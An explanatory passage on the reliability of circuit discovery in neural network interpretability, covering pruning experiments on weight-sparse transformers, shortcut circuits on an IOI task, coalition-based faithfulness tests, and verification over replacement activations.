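This worry came up in a 2026 online discussion of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which finds circuits in models whose weights are mostly zero. A researcher replicated the main results, then pruned a model on a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find. But because pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, the circuits it finds are weak evidence about the model's real behaviours.

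In another test, the researcher pruned a model 100 times on a simplified IOI task, using only prompts whose two names differed in gender. Many of the circuits relied on a shortcut and failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the unpruned model answered about 81 per cent of those prompts correctly. These experiments mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used in the original study, so they may overstate the problem for that study's circuits.

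A commenter attributed such results to removing everything outside the circuit at once, since a search can pick removals whose effects cancel. They suggested instead removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside components. In coalition terms, a circuit C passes only if v(T) stays close to v(N) for every T that contains C. The commenter added that the adversary needs restrictions, such as using the same removals for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

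This stricter test is monotone. If a circuit passes, every larger circuit containing it also passes, because any coalition that contains the larger circuit also contains the smaller one. One pass of greedy deletion would therefore find a circuit with no redundant part, if the researcher could check every coalition. However, the circuit would be larger. In the XOR example, the only circuits that pass contain components 1 to 5, including both cancelling pairs. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether signals that always cancel in the intact model count as part of its mechanism.

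Hadad and colleagues vary the replacement values instead of the coalition. They require a circuit to agree with the model for every set of activations that the absent components could produce over a continuous range of inputs. In four small image networks, circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard 33 to 63 per cent of the time. When the search verified the standard at every step, the circuits always met it and were similar in size, but each took 3 to 90 minutes to find instead of less than a second. Verification tools can't yet handle the largest models.
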